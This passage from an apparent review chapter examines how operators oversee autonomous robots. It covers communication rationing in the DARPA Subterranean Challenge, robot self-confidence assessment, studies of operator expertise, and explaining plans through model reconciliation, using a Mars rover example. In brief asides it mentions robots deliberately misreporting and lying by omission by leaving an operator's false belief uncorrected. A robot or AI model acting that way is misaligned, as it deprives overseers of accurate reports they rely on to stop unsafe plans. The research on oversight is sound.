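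Weighting each correction by the robot's confidence would reduce this problem. Suppose the robot and the operator disagree about a cell, and the robot is right with probability *p*. If the operator accepts the robot's version, the expected reduction in error is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. This is 0.8 when *p* is 0.9 and zero when *p* is 0.5. The method works only if the robot's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

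Both rewards also count all cells equally. For the rover with two samples to fetch, a picture that corrected ten cells behind the base would score higher than one that corrected a single sandy cell on the direct route, even though only the sandy cell affects the choice of route.

### What teams sent from underground

Teams in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition held by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves, had to ration messages from real robots. Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues (2022) explain in *CERBERUS* that the size, shape and materials of underground spaces make it hard to maintain a link with enough bandwidth. In the final, in September 2021, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and mannequins representing survivors. A report scored a point if it named the object correctly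 and placed it within five metres of its true position. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots, from a base station outside.

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes how the winning team divided the data from its walking and flying robots into two classes. Every robot within range continuously sent its status, map data and reports of objects it had found. Only the robot the operator had selected sent camera streams, which it compressed and sent at a reduced frame rate. The operator could also request more detailed laser scans or a snapshot of the ground heights around a walking robot.

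The team restricted the video to save bandwidth and to help the operator concentrate on one robot at a time. In the two earlier rounds, the operator had made a significant fraction of the mistakes. The team blamed the pressure of competition, too little practice in unknown environments, and having to control several robots through several computers. For the final, it added the option to hold back video and moved all the controls to a single computer.

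The robots also searched their own pictures for objects. Each walking robot analysed three pictures a second from each of four colour cameras, or 43,200 an hour. It combined repeated sightings of an object and sent one report once its confidence was high enough. The operator saw the report with a picture and could accept it, reject it or correct the object's type. This check was useful because each team had limited attempts to score. The operator could also watch the selected robot's video and report objects that the software had missed.

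Sending a report could also reduce the time a robot had to explore. If a walking robot lost its connection, it normally retraced its path until it was back in range. The operator could instead let it explore out of contact for a fixed time, and it stored any reports until it returned.

Team MARBLE, which came third, also sent maps and selected findings. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team's robots could send only the parts of their maps that had changed. Whenever a robot was in range, the operator could see its position, current activity, goal and intended path. The operator could send the robot to a new place or steer it with a joystick, but intervened only five times in the hour-long prize run.

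In both systems, software added the robots' data to the displayed map, so the operator did not have to work out a wall's position from a photograph. This avoids the misjudged distances seen in CoNav-Maze and can take far less data. One bit can record whether a maze cell is a wall, while a 180-kilobyte picture takes about 1.4 million bits. A picture justifies the extra data when it shows something the map leaves out, such as whether a red shape is a backpack. Even with a perfect display, the operator may not notice what changed.

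Sending pictures only on request has a weakness too, because operators have to suspect that something is there before they ask to see it. The CoNav-Maze robot that stopped to show an unknown opening didn't need a request. The competition can't show which approach is better, because the teams also differed in their robots and software, and their accounts don't isolate the effect of sending less video.

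An updated map would settle the disagreement over the rover's route, because the operator would then expect the ridge as well. But the operator would still expect four crossings, and would think that the rover's single return trip would leave a sample behind.

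## Telling the operator what the robot can and cannot do

The operator in the rover example believes the rover can carry only one sample when it can carry two. Underestimating a robot leads to false stops, because a plan that depends on the unknown ability seems sure to fail. Overestimating a robot leads to misses. Suppose the rover's sample rack has cracked and now holds only one sample, but the operator still expects it to hold two and the rover's planner is still set for two. The rover would start its 90-minute return trip by the ridge, the operator would see no reason to object, and one sample would be left behind.

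A rover with a sound rack could correct the first mistake by reporting that it can carry two samples. Knowing this general ability helps the operator predict every later trip, but whether the rover will bring both samples back today also depends on the route, the ground and the battery. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a delivery truck. A general statement is that the truck can carry heavy loads through city streets in hot, humid weather, while a specific one covers a particular road network, a range of 80 kilometres, a load of 200 kilograms and a top speed of 50 kilometres per hour.

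An operator can use a reliable estimate of a plan's chance of success without understanding the plan. With the figures given earlier for the 100 surprising plans, stopping a plan was worthwhile only if the chance of harm was above 5 per cent. If the rover reliably reported a 2 per cent chance of failure for the ridge trip, the operator should let it make the trip. But the operator would still believe that the rover carries only one sample at a time, so the next plan like this would be just as surprising.

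### How a robot computes its confidence

A robot's *self-assessment* is its estimate of how likely it is to succeed at a task. Israelsen and colleagues have developed a framework for producing one, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, in which confidence is a number that the software calculates from five factors.

| Factor | Question | Example for the rover |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | Did the software translate the request into the right goal? | The operator wants both samples, not just one |
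| Model and data | Do the model's predictions match what the robot observes? | A crossing by the ridge really takes about 45 minutes |
| Solver quality | Did the planner find a good enough solution? | The planner had time to compare both routes |
| Expected outcome | How do the likely results compare with what the operator requires? | Both samples arrive before a deadline |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks turn out? | Earlier trips with two samples succeeded |

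Israelsen and colleagues give full calculations only for solver quality and expected outcome. The other three factors are harder to measure. For instance, nobody has a straightforward way to test whether a model includes everything about a task that matters to the user.

The calculations apply to robots that plan with a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of every result, and a reward or penalty for each step. From it, the planner works out a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation the robot may meet. To assess the expected outcome, the software then proceeds as follows:

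1. It takes a minimum acceptable result from the operator or another person.
2. It simulates the task many times, following the robot's policy and drawing chance events from the robot's model.
3. It averages the amounts by which the runs beat the minimum, counting a run that falls short as zero. Call this average *U*.
4. It averages the shortfalls in the same way, counting a run that meets the minimum as zero. Call this average *L*.
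5. It calculates the confidence as (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*).

The result is −1 if every run falls short, 1 if none does, and 0 if gains and shortfalls balance.

Suppose the operator wants both samples within 120 minutes. In 80 of 100 simulated runs, the rover returns after 90 minutes, 30 minutes early. In the other 20, it drops a sample and has to make a second return trip, so it finishes after 180 minutes, 60 minutes late. *U* is then 0.8 × 30 = 24, *L* is 0.2 × 60 = 12, and the confidence is 12/36, or about 0.33. If the operator allows 180 minutes, no run is late and the confidence rises to 1, although the rover and the ground are the same. An operator therefore needs to know which standard was used to calculate the confidence.

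The number is also not a probability. In one example from Israelsen and colleagues, a robot is equally likely to finish 25 points above the minimum or 5 points below it. Its confidence is 0.67, but it falls short half the time.

### The doughnut truck and the motorcycle gang

In the main example in the paper by Israelsen and colleagues, an autonomous truck delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for reaching its destination. If the minimum acceptable total is zero, the truck has to arrive within about ten steps without being caught.

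In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, so the truck's confidence was negative. The planner had found the best possible policy, so the low value reflected a hard task. The researchers then simulated 1,000 runs on each of three other networks, keeping the truck's general abilities the same. On the first, the truck could not reach its destination without being intercepted. The second had a few ways past the gang, but confidence remained low. The third had several escape routes, and confidence was much higher.

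A low confidence value can also come from poor planning. When the researchers used a policy that the planner had not finished improving, every run on the easy third network ended below zero, and the confidence was −1. An operator who saw only that number might blame the roads and cancel the delivery, when the truck only needed more time to compute. The solver quality factor can reveal the problem because it compares the planner's results with those expected from a trusted planner. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both factors in such cases.

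They also describe an experiment in which 255 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, approved or cancelled deliveries of this kind. Participants lost a lot if they approved a delivery that the gang intercepted, and a little if they cancelled a delivery. Those who received reports on both expected outcome and solver quality completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, and said they trusted the truck slightly more.

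### Informed reports and random ones

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave people more control over the robot. They asked 155 online participants to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. The participants' map showed only obstacles near the robot and areas it had already explored. Debris could throw the robot off course when it drove itself, and a crater ended the task. Participants could drive, let the robot drive, switch between the two at any time, or abort.

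Each task began with 5 points towards a bonus. Participants lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for every move they made themselves. If the only options were aborting and letting the robot drive on, aborting was the better choice when the chance of failure was above 60 per cent. This threshold is far higher than the 5 per cent in the earlier example, so the study provides little evidence about how people would behave if a failure meant losing an expensive robot.

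Before each task, the software simulated 100 runs and turned the outcome assessment into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. Every participant did some tasks without a report. For the remaining tasks, the researchers randomly assigned each person to receive either these reports or labels picked at random. They also assigned each person either a robot that followed its policy or one that ignored it half the time and moved at random.

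Participants had significantly fewer failures with informed reports than without any. They also aborted more often when they saw a report, perhaps because they took a low label to mean that the task was difficult. Some of the avoided failures may have become aborts instead of successes. Conlon and colleagues do not separate the aborts that prevented a failure from those that halted a robot about to succeed, so the study can't show whether the reports reduced false stops.

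The researchers measured who did the driving by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total. If the robot made 30 moves and the participant 10, the score was 0.5. Participants drove more themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" informed report than after a "good" or "very good" one. Their trust, measured by questionnaire, was slightly higher with informed reports than with none, but the difference was not statistically significant. Trust rose substantially when the robot drove well. The reports seem to have affected how people used the robot more than how much they trusted it.

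The random labels contained no information about the task, so any effect they had must have come from the presence of a report. They also imitated a robot that assesses itself badly. When the researchers analysed informed and random reports together, participants tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate. People watching automated vehicles followed text messages in a similar way in Bogg and Birrell's experiment. However, Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their tests of failures and trust, so their study doesn't establish how much damage a wrong report does.

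The five labels would also be too coarse for some decisions. If gains and shortfalls are equally large, the confidence formula reduces to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of success. The label "very good" begins at 0.75, so it covers every chance of success from 87.5 to 100 per cent. An operator who should stop any plan with more than a 5 per cent chance of failure could not tell from this label whether to stop a plan.

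### Reassessing during the task

All these reports came before the robot set off, and falling debris or a new obstacle can make their forecasts worthless. Repeating the simulations at every step would keep the forecasts current but could take too much computing power. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a method that repeats them only when the robot observes something unexpected.

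The software stores the predictions from the first set of simulations and compares them with what the robot observes at each step. It does this with a *surprise index*, the total probability of all observations the model rated less likely than the actual one. Suppose the model gives a 60 per cent chance of seeing no craters, 30 per cent for one, 7 per cent for two and 3 per cent for three. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.03. If the index is below 0.05, the software simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current position and issues a new report.

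The researchers tested this in a simulated delivery task with craters, dust that degraded the robot's sensors, and three possible destinations. The robot chose the destination for which its confidence was highest, and it made 100 attempts in each condition. When the map stayed correct, assessing once at the start worked as well as reassessing, and both led to more deliveries than choosing at random. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge, reassessing led to significantly more deliveries than assessing once or choosing at random. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished.

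A rise matters as much as a fall, because an operator who has taken over can learn from it that the robot could now manage alone. But no operators took part in these experiments. The robot assessed itself using a model that had the same rules of movement as the simulated world and lacked only the obstacles the robot had not yet seen. The experiments therefore tested recovery from an outdated map, not from a mistaken model of the robot's own abilities.

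In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the same researchers turned the surprise index into a measure of the model factor. The software calculates the index for each quantity the designers chose, such as the robot's position, and uses the lowest value. In tests with simulated and real robots, the measure responded to unexpected observations. The researchers also showed how an operator could use the new reports to decide how much autonomy to allow, but this small demonstration did not measure whether people made better decisions.

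### What experienced operators do differently

Operators can also learn a robot's abilities by working with it. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied how much this experience changes their decisions. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, 27 participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels based on places that had caused trouble in the field. The study classed 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced.

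Participants watched recordings of the robot's runs, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. They could intervene once in each tunnel, by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next. They had built a failure into each run, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage or turning back into a tunnel it had already explored. Their reference time for intervening was the moment when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds.

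Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced participants. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or coming close to a wall. The others waited longer because they knew the robot sometimes freed itself. One intermediate participant gave it 10 to 20 seconds to do so. Intervening early wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the robot was going to fail later and a good waypoint could have prevented that.

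But the novices' waypoints did not help much. Experienced participants placed theirs more consistently and pointed the robot away from the trouble. Novices and intermediate participants often pointed it in an unhelpful direction, and in one scenario they sent it into the narrow tunnel where it would get stuck. The robot explored significantly more ground than it did alone after interventions by experienced or intermediate participants, but not after interventions by novices, some of which reduced the area it covered.

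In the third tunnel, the robot did better without any help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end, when it made its one real mistake by choosing a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The others either missed it or had already used their intervention while the robot was doing well.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Nineteen participants rated their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10. Novices averaged 7.0, intermediate participants 4.2 and experienced participants 6.8.

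These differences are uncertain because only five participants were experienced. The statistical analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each participant made four, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The recording stopped at the first intervention, so participants could not see its effect or correct it, whereas a real operator could.

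All but two participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most preferred being asked to having to notice the problem themselves. This preference seemed strongest among novices, but the effect of expertise was not significant. The study did not test actual requests, which also have to come at the right time, or self-assessments. However, the results suggest that telling novices the robot sometimes frees itself if given time might have helped them.

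### What the robot's model leaves out

The main objection to self-assessment is that a robot computes it from its own model and so cannot account for anything the model omits. If the rover is modelled as holding two samples in its cracked rack, every simulated trip will bring back two. Running more simulations won't correct an error in the model. If the chance of success under the model is 50 per cent, 100 runs will typically estimate it to within about 5 percentage points and 10,000 runs to within about half a point, but both estimates will be wrong if the model is wrong. Israelsen and colleagues accept this limitation and write that such a robot can at best "only detect whatever it is designed to look for". This problem arises even when a robot reports honestly, and deliberate misreporting would be a further problem.

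Comparing predictions with observations, as the surprise index does, partly solves the problem. It can reveal that something is wrong even if the model doesn't include the cause. For example, a damaged wheel might leave the robot in an unexpected position. But the robot must measure the right quantity, and the evidence may come too late. If the rover never checks its rack, it won't detect the crack until the second sample falls out.

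Another check is to compare a robot's past forecasts with what happened. Israelsen and colleagues point to the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If a robot forecasts a 90 per cent chance of success for each of ten tasks and succeeds at nine, its score is 0.09. If it succeeds at only five, the score is 0.41, and the operator has good reason to discount its forecasts. A robot that correctly predicts its own failures also gets a low score, because the score measures the accuracy of the forecasts, not the robot's skill. The check works best for robots that do many similar tasks. A rover entering new terrain has few past forecasts to compare.

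In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues instead have the robot track its designers' assumptions, such as that its wheels grip the ground. The robot checks whether these hold before, during and after a task, and uses the results to estimate its chance of success. This can catch a false assumption before it causes a failure, but only if the designers included that assumption. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot depends on an enormous number of assumptions and that designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. Checking them all could take more computing than the planning itself.

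*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment that estimates whether the first is correct. This could help if some kinds of situation regularly cause errors in the first assessment. But if neither assessment uses information about the rack, the second will not detect the crack either.

People sometimes have information that the robot lacks. Perseverance's planners, for example, knew from its mechanical design that it could free itself after its wheels had turned without progress. But people can use such knowledge to correct a robot's self-assessment only if they know what assumptions it rests on. A report of "very good confidence" gives the rover's operator nothing to check. "Both samples back in 90 minutes, if the ridge is firm and the rack holds two" includes two assumptions, and an engineer who had seen a picture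 of the crack could reject the one about the rack.

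## Explaining a plan by correcting the operator's model

To understand why the rover is taking the 90-minute trip by the ridge, its operator needs to know that there is sand on the direct route and that the rover can carry both samples at once. The camera's recalibration does not affect the trip. A robot that has a copy of the operator's model can pick out the useful facts by comparing that model with its own.

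*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) sets out a method called *model reconciliation*, in which the robot keeps its plan and explains it by telling the operator where their two models differ. The robot could instead switch to a plan that the operator expects, but that plan may be less efficient. Most earlier planning software explained a plan in terms of its own model, which helps an expert who knows that model but not an operator with a different one.

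The software represents each model as a list of statements about the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions. For each action, the list includes its cost, its effects and its preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take the action. A correction adds or removes one statement in the operator's list and must bring that list closer to the robot's. Without this rule, a robot could give false explanations.

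The plan must be optimal in the robot's model, which means that no other plan there reaches the goal at a lower cost. An explanation is *complete* if its corrections make the same plan optimal in the operator's model too:

C(π, M′) = C\*(M′)

Here π is the robot's plan, M′ is the operator's model after the corrections, C(π, M′) is the cost of the plan in that model, and C\*(M′) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A plan that can't work in a model has infinite cost there. A *minimally complete explanation* is a complete explanation with the fewest possible corrections.

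### Eight ways to explain the ridge trip

The rover's model differs from the operator's about the sand, the carrying capacity and the camera. The rover can disclose or withhold each difference, which gives eight possible sets of corrections. In the table, replacing one value with another counts as a single correction.

| What the rover discloses | Best plan in the operator's model | The rover's plan in the operator's model |
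|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Four direct crossings, 80 minutes | Impossible |
| Sand | Four crossings by the ridge, 180 minutes | Impossible |
| Capacity | Two direct crossings, 40 minutes | 90 minutes, 50 too long |
| Camera | Four direct crossings, 80 minutes | Impossible |
| Sand and capacity | Two crossings by the ridge, 90 minutes | Optimal |
| Sand and camera | Four crossings by the ridge, 180 minutes | Impossible |
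| Capacity and camera | Two direct crossings, 40 minutes | 90 minutes, 50 too long |
| All three | Two crossings by the ridge, 90 minutes | Optimal |

If the rover discloses only the sand, the operator will expect it to take the ridge but will still think it can carry only one sample at a time, so the plan will still seem impossible. If it discloses only its carrying capacity, the plan will seem possible, but the operator will expect a 40-minute trip by the direct route. The rover's 90-minute plan will then look 50 minutes too long, compared with 10 before the correction. A single true correction can therefore make a good plan look slower by comparison. Disclosing both facts makes the plan optimal in the operator's model, so they form the minimally complete explanation, and the rover doesn't need to mention the camera.

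Two simpler rules for choosing which differences to send do worse. If the rover sent only the differences that concern actions in its own plan, it would report its carrying capacity but not the sand on the direct route, which its plan never uses. Sending every difference would always give a complete explanation, but a real robot's model may differ from the operator's in hundreds of irrelevant ways.

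The rover can sometimes say less if the operator asks about a particular alternative. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes explanations that only have to show that the robot's plan is at least as good as the plans the person names. If the operator asks why the rover won't make four crossings by the ridge, it only has to mention its carrying capacity, because its plan takes 90 minutes and four ridge crossings would take 180. If the operator asks about four direct crossings, the rover has to mention the sand as well.

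### Searching for the smallest explanation

The software uses A\* search, a standard method, to find a minimally complete explanation. It explores the options with the fewest corrections first.

1. The search starts with the operator's uncorrected model.
2. A planner finds the best plan in that model, and the software compares its cost with the cost of the robot's plan.
3. If the costs are equal, the search stops and returns the corrections made so far.
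4. Otherwise, the software adds each remaining correction in turn, which produces several new models. It skips any model that it has already examined.
5. It picks one of the waiting models with the fewest corrections and goes back to step 2.

The search tries smaller sets of corrections first, so the first complete explanation it finds is one of the smallest. Among sets of the same size, it starts with corrections that concern the robot's plan or the plan the operator would currently expect, so for the rover it tries the camera correction last.

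Step 2 is slow because it solves a planning problem for each set of differences it tests, and each additional difference doubles the number of possible sets. Ten differences give 1,024 sets, and twenty give over a million. When Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on a block-stacking benchmark, one problem took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

How many corrections a robot can leave out depends on the task. When the operator's model differed from the robot's in ten ways, the explanations needed two or three corrections in the block-stacking problems and one or two in a rover benchmark. In a delivery benchmark with five differences, they needed four or five, so the robot could leave out at most one.

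The researchers also tried replacing the test for optimality with three faster checks. First, the robot's plan must work in the corrected model. Second, either that plan must look more efficient than before, or the plan the operator expected must no longer work. Third, every action must contribute something that a later action or the goal requires. These checks were often as good as the full test in the benchmarks, but they would fail for the rover. They would accept the carrying capacity as a full explanation because correcting it makes an impossible plan possible. The operator would then still expect a 40-minute trip.

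### Explanations that later corrections cannot undo

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the operator learns another fact. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its "tuck" action does both. The operator thinks Fetch can move in any posture and that tucking affects only the arm.

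The Fetch robot plans to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. The tuck looks like a wasted step to the operator. Telling the operator that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan optimal in the operator's model. But if the operator later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to lack a step, because the operator doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

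An explanation is *monotonic* if it stays complete no matter what further differences the robot discloses. The paper's monotonic explanation for Fetch has two corrections: tucking also lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso. An equally good explanation would keep the original correction and add that tucking lowers the torso.

The search for the smallest monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's model and putting the operator's errors back in. It looks for the largest group of errors that can remain without ever making the plan look wrong. For the rover, only the error about the camera can remain, so the corrections about the sand and the carrying capacity also form the smallest monotonic explanation. This search can take far longer. In the rover benchmark it took between 34 and 63 minutes, while the search for a minimally complete explanation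 took less than two. The extra time is easier to justify on a long mission, where a later explanation could otherwise invalidate an earlier one.

### How people give and use these explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people in a second paper, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first of two studies, 22 participants played a robot inside a damaged building. They saw the true map and the outdated one that a teammate outside had, and had to explain 12 plans by marking changes on the teammate's map.

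Twelve participants had to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently produce such explanations, but they don't do so by default, at least when there are few differences to mark. In the first group, more participants considered map corrections necessary than considered them sufficient. Many added written notes, and some participants compared the plan's cost with that of alternatives.

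In the second study, 27 participants played the operator and judged the robot's plans on the same 12 maps. They knew that their map might differ from the robot's. They could call each plan optimal, call it workable but not optimal, or pass. Before answering, they could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Because a correct judgement scored 70 points more than a wrong one, asking improved the expected score if it raised the chance of being right by just over 7 percentage points.

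A large majority of participants who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. Some explanations showed only that a plan would work, without proving it optimal, and participants generally noticed the difference. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

Even when the plan was optimal on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The method assumes people can find the best plan in their own model as reliably as the robot's planner can, and these requests suggest they can't. Sreedharan and colleagues recommend comparing the plan with an alternative the person has in mind, or breaking the problem into smaller parts.

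The second study provides little evidence about oversight. Participants believed they would lose 400 points if they accepted an unworkable plan, but the researchers never showed them one, so the study could not measure how many bad plans they would have accepted. It had no comparison group without access to explanations, and people who asked for one may have differed from those who didn't. The maps differed only in where rubble blocked the way, so the study tested gaps in the operator's map, not gaps in the operator's knowledge of what the robot can do. The reported numbers also need some caution because the paper's counts of cases add up to 447, although 27 people judging 12 maps each would give only 324.

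### Sending corrections one at a time

A long explanation can be hard to absorb, especially for an operator with other work to do. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) has the robot spread its corrections over the course of the plan, giving each one shortly before the action that would otherwise look wrong.

For the ridge trip, the rover would first tell the operator about the sand. The operator would then expect four crossings by the ridge, so the rover's departure in that direction would make sense. At the site, before loading the second sample, the rover would tell the operator how much it can carry. The reverse order would fail because an operator who knew only about the carrying capacity would expect the rover to leave by the direct route.

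The researchers tested this online with a simulated Mars rover. Participants did not know that the rover's storage and memory were limited or that it had to calibrate its camera before taking pictures. They watched 30 actions, including two that the researchers had inserted at random, and marked any that seemed questionable. They also had to solve spatial puzzles, which made the task more demanding.

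| When the corrections arrived | Actions questioned, out of 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 7.3 | 80% |
| At random points during the plan | 8.8 | 75% |
| When needed (three versions of the method) | 4.9 to 5.3 | 85 to 87% |

Participants questioned the fewest actions and reported a lower workload when the corrections arrived as needed. Sending the corrections at random times was worse than sending them all at the start, so the benefit came from good timing, not just from splitting up the information.

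However, the study can't show whether the method helped people notice bad actions, because Zakershahrak and colleagues excluded responses that failed to identify the two inserted actions. This left 94 of the 150 people recruited. Each group of 30 kept 18 to 20 people, so the exclusions give no sign that better timing helped.

The method also works better for an operator who watches the plan unfold than for one who must approve it in advance. When the rover departs, its operator would still expect the job to take 180 minutes and would not know that the plan depended on carrying two samples at once.

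Even when the operator needs the whole explanation before the plan starts, the robot can choose the order in which it presents the facts. Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (*Order Matters*, 2020) asked participants to guide a trapped person out of a damaged building by reporting changes such as fires and power cuts. Software learned from these reports which orders people preferred. On new scenarios, its order matched 23 of 27 human responses. People seemed to prefer an order in which each new fact only slightly changed the plan the listener expected.

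By that standard, the rover should explain its carrying capacity first. The operator's expected time would go from 80 minutes to 40 and then to 90, a total change of 90 minutes. Starting with the sand would take it from 80 to 180 and back to 90, a total change of 190. The best order for explaining the plan before departure is thus the opposite of the best order during the trip.

In a second test, participants had to find a safe way out of a damaged nuclear plant after receiving warnings in one of three orders. With the learned order, 26 of 27 found the correct plan, compared with 41 of 48 with a random order and 8 of 12 when the warnings followed distance from the start. The learned order also reduced reported workload. But the difference in success between the learned and random orders could easily be due to chance, and the researchers used only 87 of 163 responses.

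### When the robot is unsure what the operator knows

All these methods need a copy of the operator's model, and the 2017 paper assumes that the robot has an accurate one. An error in that copy can spoil the explanation. If the rover wrongly assumed that the operator already knew its carrying capacity, it would tell the operator only about the sand. The operator would still think the plan impossible and probably stop it.

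Sreedharan and colleagues handle uncertainty about the operator's model with explanations that work for several possible models. Suppose the rover knows that the operator hasn't heard about the sand, and estimates an 80 per cent chance that the operator knows the rover's carrying capacity. Telling the operator only about the sand then has an 80 per cent chance of explaining the plan. Disclosing both facts works in either case, although the operator may already know the carrying capacity.

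The robot can't check every possible model when many details are uncertain, since ten details already give 1,024 models. If the uncertain details are preconditions, effects, starting conditions or goals, it only needs to check two extreme models. In the strictest model, every uncertain detail makes the task harder, so a plan that works there works in all the others. In the most permissive model, every uncertain detail makes the task easier, so if no plan is better than the robot's there, none is better in any of the others. The rover's strictest model has a capacity of one sample, and its most permissive has a capacity of two. If the rover tells the operator only about the sand, no plan is better than its own in the most permissive model, but its plan fails in the strictest.

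The robot could also ask the operator a question before explaining. If the rover asked about its carrying capacity, it would need one correction after a yes and two after a no, or 1.2 on average. Counting the question, that makes 2.2 messages, compared with two for disclosing both facts immediately. On Mars, the answer would also take 8 to 48 minutes to come back. Asking is more useful when one answer can rule out many possible models. But the answer may reveal that the operator holds a false belief that happens to make the plan look right. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that leaves such a belief uncorrected could be seen as lying by omission.

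### Inferring the difference from a question

The operator's question can also show where their model differs from the robot's. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) used such questions in a wheelchair with a robotic arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user guides the arm with a joystick, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a cup. If the robot doesn't offer an action the user expects, the user can ask why.

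Suppose the user asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model, which is software trained to process and produce text, picks out the action and the object. It matches them with the robot's own names, such as "mug_green", and makes up to four checks:

1. Does the robot's database of known objects include a green cup?
2. Can the robot already carry out the action? If so, there is nothing to correct.
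3. Has the robot located a green cup in the room?
4. Is an unmet precondition blocking the action? If not, the software concludes that the robot has not learned the action.

The robot bases its explanation on the first check that reveals a problem. It does not need a complete model of the user, because the user's question already contains the relevant belief.

Besch and colleagues tested the system's explanations and its suggested remedies on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The system was always right about whether it had located an object, and was right about unmet preconditions roughly 79 per cent of the time. Many of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's database, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its Ikea product name. Adding a dictionary of these names raised accuracy on preconditions to 92 per cent. One of the researchers and the same language model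 judged the answers and largely agreed. No users took part, so the evaluation measured whether the explanations were correct, not whether they led to better decisions.

The system would need major changes to help the rover's operator. It answers questions about why the robot can't do something, which people ask when they expect too much of it, but the rover's operator expects too little. The system also doesn't yet explain why one plan is better than another. And because it waits for a question, it can't help an operator who sees nothing wrong.

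### When the robot's own model is wrong

Model reconciliation treats a correction as true if it agrees with the robot's model, even if that model is wrong. Suppose again that the rover's rack has cracked and holds only one sample, while the rover's model still has a capacity of two. This time the operator correctly believes the capacity is one. The rover would still "correct" this figure to two, and an operator who accepted the correction would let the rover leave a sample behind, when without the explanation they would have stopped the plan.

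An engineer who knew about the crack could still reject the correction. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for such disputes in their 2017 paper, and the robot's model may then be the one to change.

Besch and colleagues built a version of this into their wheelchair. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software updates the robot's model. If the robot can't find an object, the same language model searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the system adds the object to the robot's model because the user says it is there, and asks the user to steer the arm towards it.

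The wheelchair user can see the drawer, but a distant operator with an old map can't see the robot's surroundings. A robot that accepted every objection from such an operator could replace good information with bad. If the rover's operator insisted that the direct route was firm, the rover should not simply delete the sand from its map.

Keeping an explanation short can also hide signs of an error. The rover left out the recalibrated camera because it didn't affect the plan. But if the rover used that camera to detect the sand and the calibration was faulty, there may be no sand. An engineer who knew of problems with the calibration would want to know that the camera had been recalibrated. The search checks whether a fact affects the plan's cost, but it doesn't check whether the fact affects how much the operator should trust the other facts.

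### The best plan can still be unsafe

A complete explanation shows that no better plan exists in the corrected model, but an operator deciding whether to stop a robot needs to know how likely the plan is to cause harm. Suppose the ridge trip carries a 10 per cent chance that the rover will tip over, and neither model includes this risk. The plan would be optimal in both models, and the explanation would remove the operator's last reasons to object, even though the operator in the earlier example should stop any plan with a risk above 5 per cent.

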